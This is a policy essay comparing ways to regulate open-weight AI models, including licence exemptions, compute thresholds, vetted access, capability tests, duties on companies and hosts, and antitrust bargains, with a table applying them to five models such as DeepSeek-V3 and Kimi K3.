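The reported White House decision of August 2026 is the clearest example of a general exemption. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* supports it on the grounds that foreign open models will remain available, and adds that making a biological weapon also requires laboratory access, materials and practical skill, which governments can control instead. The industry letter on open weights, as published by Microsoft (2026), is less absolute. It concedes that developers lose control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace, but rejects prohibition as the response.

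The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, objects that a law can't deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any open model, whatever officials learn about it. A general exemption for open models would also let a company avoid a test by publishing the weights, and publication can't be reversed. Supporters could reply that giving away a valuable model would cost far more than a test. That is probably true for OpenAI, but less so for Meta, whose business doesn't depend on selling access to models.

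The exemption would also need a rule on timing. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. If a promise to release the weights were enough for the exemption, a developer could skip the test and then keep the weights private.

### An exemption below a compute threshold

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, makes much the same case for a compute threshold as Heim and Koessler. It argues that officials can verify training compute fairly easily and that a high threshold automatically exempts smaller developers, whether their models are open or closed.

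DeepSeek-V3 has already shown how a capable model can fall below such a threshold. Regulators have also been able to track chips and energy to see who was building the next advanced model, and to predict roughly how capable it would be. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that they lose these abilities when progress no longer depends mainly on larger training runs.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that the compute total is also becoming harder to define. It reports industry estimates that training after the main run now takes 10–20% of the total, up from about 1%. Long runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so lawmakers have to decide whether the repeated work counts. If a model keeps learning while people use it, its training compute may never stop growing. A company could also use a very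 large model to discover a more efficient design, and lawmakers would have to decide whether a smaller model built on that design should count as large too.

Defenders can answer that these details matter only near the threshold. Adding 20% to DeepSeek-V3's training compute would bring it to only 40% of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. But then more accurate counting would not bring the model under the law either, so officials would need another way to select it for testing.

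### An exemption by licence

The EU waives three of its five ordinary duties for models that have a free and open-source licence and do not pose systemic risk. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, calls this a notable exception because many regulatory frameworks don't yet distinguish between open and closed models.

Lawmakers could require more than a licence for an exemption by asking developers to publish their training data and code. In Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren’t Enough*, Landay says that open weights let people run a model, while open source also lets them judge whether to trust it and build on it. The exemption would reward open source in this sense, which few large companies offer.

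A licence does little to stop misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. Supporters of the EU approach can reply that its exemption removes only paperwork, but that defence doesn't work if a country uses the licence to excuse developers from safety tests.

An exemption based on licence would also favour Chinese developers. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, 81% of Chinese open models with more than 20 billion parameters have a permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American ones.

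### Vetted access and staged release

*Structured access* (2022) proposes a strict form of control in which the weights stay on the developer's servers and researchers run their experiments there. The developer also has to prevent users from getting around its limits by modifying the system or working out how to copy it. A looser version gives approved researchers their own copies of the weights, as Meta did with the first LLaMA. A staged release, like that of GPT-2, widens access step by step if nothing goes wrong.

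*Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes the release of a model's components from people's practical ability to use them. A university department with one server can legally download Kimi K3 but cannot run it. The department might learn more from a closed model if the developer let it run experiments on the developer's machines.

Özcan and colleagues would base the degree of openness on demonstrated safety. A developer would publish a model's weights only with credible evidence that people could manage the risks, and would otherwise restrict access. In an earlier article, they compared this with restricted access to medical databases, but warned that AI would need its own carefully designed system.

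An independent committee could decide who gets access, as often happens with medical data, to keep companies from turning down their critics. It could judge the research plan and the laboratory's security without considering whether the company would like the results.

Restricting access may also only delay the spread of a capability. Hugging Face wrote in its *2024 NTIA Response* (2024) that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one. But a delay of a few months is useful if software makers use it to fix the faults that the restricted model found.

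### Capability tests before publication

In July 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests, tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, according to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*.

Before a developer published an open model, an official or independent tester could run a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. If the model passed, the developer could publish it under any licence. If it failed, the developer could still host it with safeguards.

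AI Central's *Cui Bono* points out that Amodei's three measures suit Anthropic's commercial position. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe makes a milder version of this criticism in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thinks many people in the industry are sincere about safety, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are also vulnerable to cheaper rivals. This conflict of interest is a good reason to keep those companies from designing the tests, but it doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary.

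Testing before publication also means asking the government for permission to publish. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner rejects any such requirement for model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that a licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. For example, a law could let the developer publish if officials missed a deadline, and require the government to prove the danger in court before blocking a release. These protections would help small developers most, because they cannot withstand a long wait.

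### Duties on large companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of each model. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The possible duties they suggest range from regular public disclosures to independent safety audits and, at the strictest, inspections like those at nuclear power plants.

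A company-based law can cover dangers that do not come from a single model, such as an employee sabotaging security systems or someone stealing a valuable training method. It also avoids arguments over when an altered model counts as new. The company would regularly report dangerous capabilities, and would separately report any major decision that substantially raised the risk of severe harm. Publishing a very capable model's weights could be one of those decisions.

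A company might try to avoid the spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and banking regulators already know how to treat firms under common control as one. So few companies work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious.

Rules based on a developer's spending have more trouble with capable models from smaller developers. At the cost DeepSeek reported, it could have repeated V3's final training run about 178 times before spending $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread well beyond the largest companies, but they argue that the frontier companies would still need regulation, and they recommend large investments in protecting critical infrastructure.

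State laws already combine a revenue threshold with a compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would apply its full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending, according to thezvi. A small open developer would not be subject to that scheme even if its model were as capable as a large company's.

### Duties on hosts and deployers

Three kinds of business can come between a developer and the public. A model-sharing platform such as Hugging Face stores the files, a cloud company runs the model for customers, and a deployer builds it into a product. MacCarthy would enforce a ban on models that had failed a safety assessment by requiring platforms to remove the files and cloud companies to refuse to run the models.

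The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* argues that regulators and prosecutors should focus on "conduct, not code". This approach leaves lawful users and hosts alone, but prosecutors usually act after someone has done harm and may never find a criminal who is abroad.

MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that weights spread around the world within minutes and that a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that a ban would still drive the model underground, where ordinary users and companies would rarely go. He accepts that a ban could not reach servers in other countries without international cooperation, especially with China.

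This would work better for large models than for small ones. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would fill 5.6 terabytes, or the memory of 70 H100 chips. Even at half a byte per parameter, they would fill the memory of 18. Most people would therefore need a hosting company to use it. But the Atlantic Council reports that more than thirty new laptops would be able to run models of about 120 billion parameters, and a host's refusal of service would not stop people from running those models on their own laptops.

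If hosts had to monitor every request, they would hold records that customers might not want created. In January 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to give news organisations 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, for a copyright case. Requiring hosts to remove or refuse specific models would protect privacy better than requiring them to monitor all users.

### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

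Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose exchanging antitrust protection for open-weight releases in their 2026 memo for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours market competition. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and American developers want protection from it so that they can cooperate on security and against distillation. Any developer that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

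Developers have a reason to want antitrust protection. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint commitment to slow AI development could look like competitors agreeing to restrict output, and that existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection.

The memo acknowledges that suitable models fall within a narrow range. They must be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and not so revealing that they threaten the developer's intellectual property. If Chinese open models trail the frontier by four to seven months, an American company that waited a year to publish each model would probably offer something worse than what users already had.

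AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* objects to letting AI companies cooperate more, because they cooperate on safety in the same areas where they compete. A company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model reaches the market. Gupta, Fuller and Speer offer independent evaluation and a regular supply of open models in return. Those models would increase competition below the frontier, but would do less to stop the largest companies from dividing the frontier among themselves. The evaluators would also need protection from pressure to approve a model just because its release was due.

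### The options applied to five releases

The table applies a simplified version of each option. OLMo 2 32B is the fully open academic model, and the original LLaMA 65B is the model whose weights went only to approved researchers. The compute exemption uses the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the capability tests begin at 10^24 FLOP, and the company rule uses Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion in annual spending.

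| Option | Llama 3.1 405B | OLMo 2 32B | DeepSeek-V3 | LLaMA 65B | Kimi K3 | Duties, and who could comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same duties for all | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Full risk tests and safeguards; hard for a non-profit |
| Exempt every downloadable model | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Exempt | Full risk tests for the rest; large companies could comply |
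| Exempt below 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Unclear | Full risk tests; large companies could comply |
| Exempt by licence | Covered | Exempt | Depends on licence terms | Covered | Depends on licence terms | Documentation; most companies could comply |
| Vetted access first | Public download delayed | Public download delayed | Public download delayed | Already complies | Public download delayed | Checks on applicants; slow and costly for small teams |
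| Tests before publication | Covered | Just covered | Covered | Exempt | Covered | Short tests, and full ones if needed; most could manage the short ones |
| Duties on large companies | Probably covered | Exempt | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Company-wide reports; every covered company could comply |
| Duties on hosts | Hosts covered | Hosts covered | Hosts covered | No outside host | Hosts covered | Removing or refusing failed models; easiest for large hosts |
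| Antitrust protection | Only if Meta joins | Outside | Outside | Would not count as open | Outside | Scheduled, tested releases; American companies that want protection |

Exempting every publicly downloadable model would treat the first LLaMA more strictly than Llama 3.1 405B, although Meta restricted access to the earlier model and trained it with much less compute. An exemption based on licence has a similar flaw, because it excludes models released only to approved researchers.

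The options that clearly cover both Chinese models also cover OLMo 2 32B. Lawmakers could exempt OLMo and still cover DeepSeek-V3 by starting the tests at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, but a slightly larger academic model would soon cross that threshold. A more lasting solution would be to keep the first tests short and have a public body pay for them when the developer is a university or non-profit.

A law that covers a Chinese model does not ensure that its developer will comply. MacCarthy would require foreign and domestic models to pass the assessment before they could enter the American market. For open weights, American platforms and cloud companies would have to enforce that requirement. Testing and duties on hosts therefore work better together than alone, though neither would stop someone from running DeepSeek-V3 on a server abroad.

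### Whether semi-open releases need their own class

In *NTIA's Balanced Approach* (2024), Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, supports NTIA's view of openness as a gradient and argues that each degree of openness has its own benefits, risks and suitable policy responses. A single legal class for semi-open models, which this view might suggest, would group together releases with very different risks, because a restrictive licence and vetted access limit different people.

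A licence like Llama's deters large competitors but not criminals, so a safety law should not reduce a developer's testing duties just because the licence limits commercial use or the number of users.

Some licence terms could still improve safety by binding hosts that obey the law. Meta's agreements with the larger companies that host Muse Spark Open could require them to watch for attacks and close abusive accounts. A regulator could give credit for such terms if the hosts followed them, especially for models too large to run at home.

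Vetted access limits who holds the weights, including people who would ignore a licence. How long this lasts depends partly on the number of copies. Suppose that each approved recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year. The chance of at least one leak among n recipients is:

1 − 0.99^n

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak is about 10% with 10 recipients and 63% with 100, and a leak is almost certain with 1,000. The 1% figure is only an illustration, but the risk grows with the number of recipients, so a small research programme deserves different treatment from a form that thousands of people can fill in.

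Developers get little credit under current law for this kind of caution. The EU's open-source exemption excludes research-only licences, and SB 53 counts making a model available to others as deployment. A narrow legal class for controlled research releases could fill the gap. The developer would keep a list of recipients, check their security and report any leak immediately. In return, it could postpone some of the duties attached to public release. It should still run basic tests for dangerous capabilities before sharing the model, because a leak could otherwise make an untested model public.

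The two kinds of restriction also affect academics differently. Llama 3's user limit makes no practical difference to a university, but Llama 4's exclusion of Europeans does. A research-only licence may suit a university even though it prevents students from starting a company with the model.

Vetted access can give academics a model that the developer would otherwise keep closed. But they usually cannot publish a version they have modified, so another team has to apply for access before it can check the results. Researchers without a well-known institution may struggle to get approval.

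Some of the other options would help academics more than a semi-open class would. The Manhattan Institute's schedule would let a laboratory plan a project around the next American release. A compute exemption would cover nearly all models that universities train. Short tests before publication would delay access to company models by perhaps a few weeks. Duties on hosting platforms need more care, because a platform that feared large fines might remove harmless academic models along with dangerous ones. Limiting the duty to models on an official list would greatly reduce that risk.
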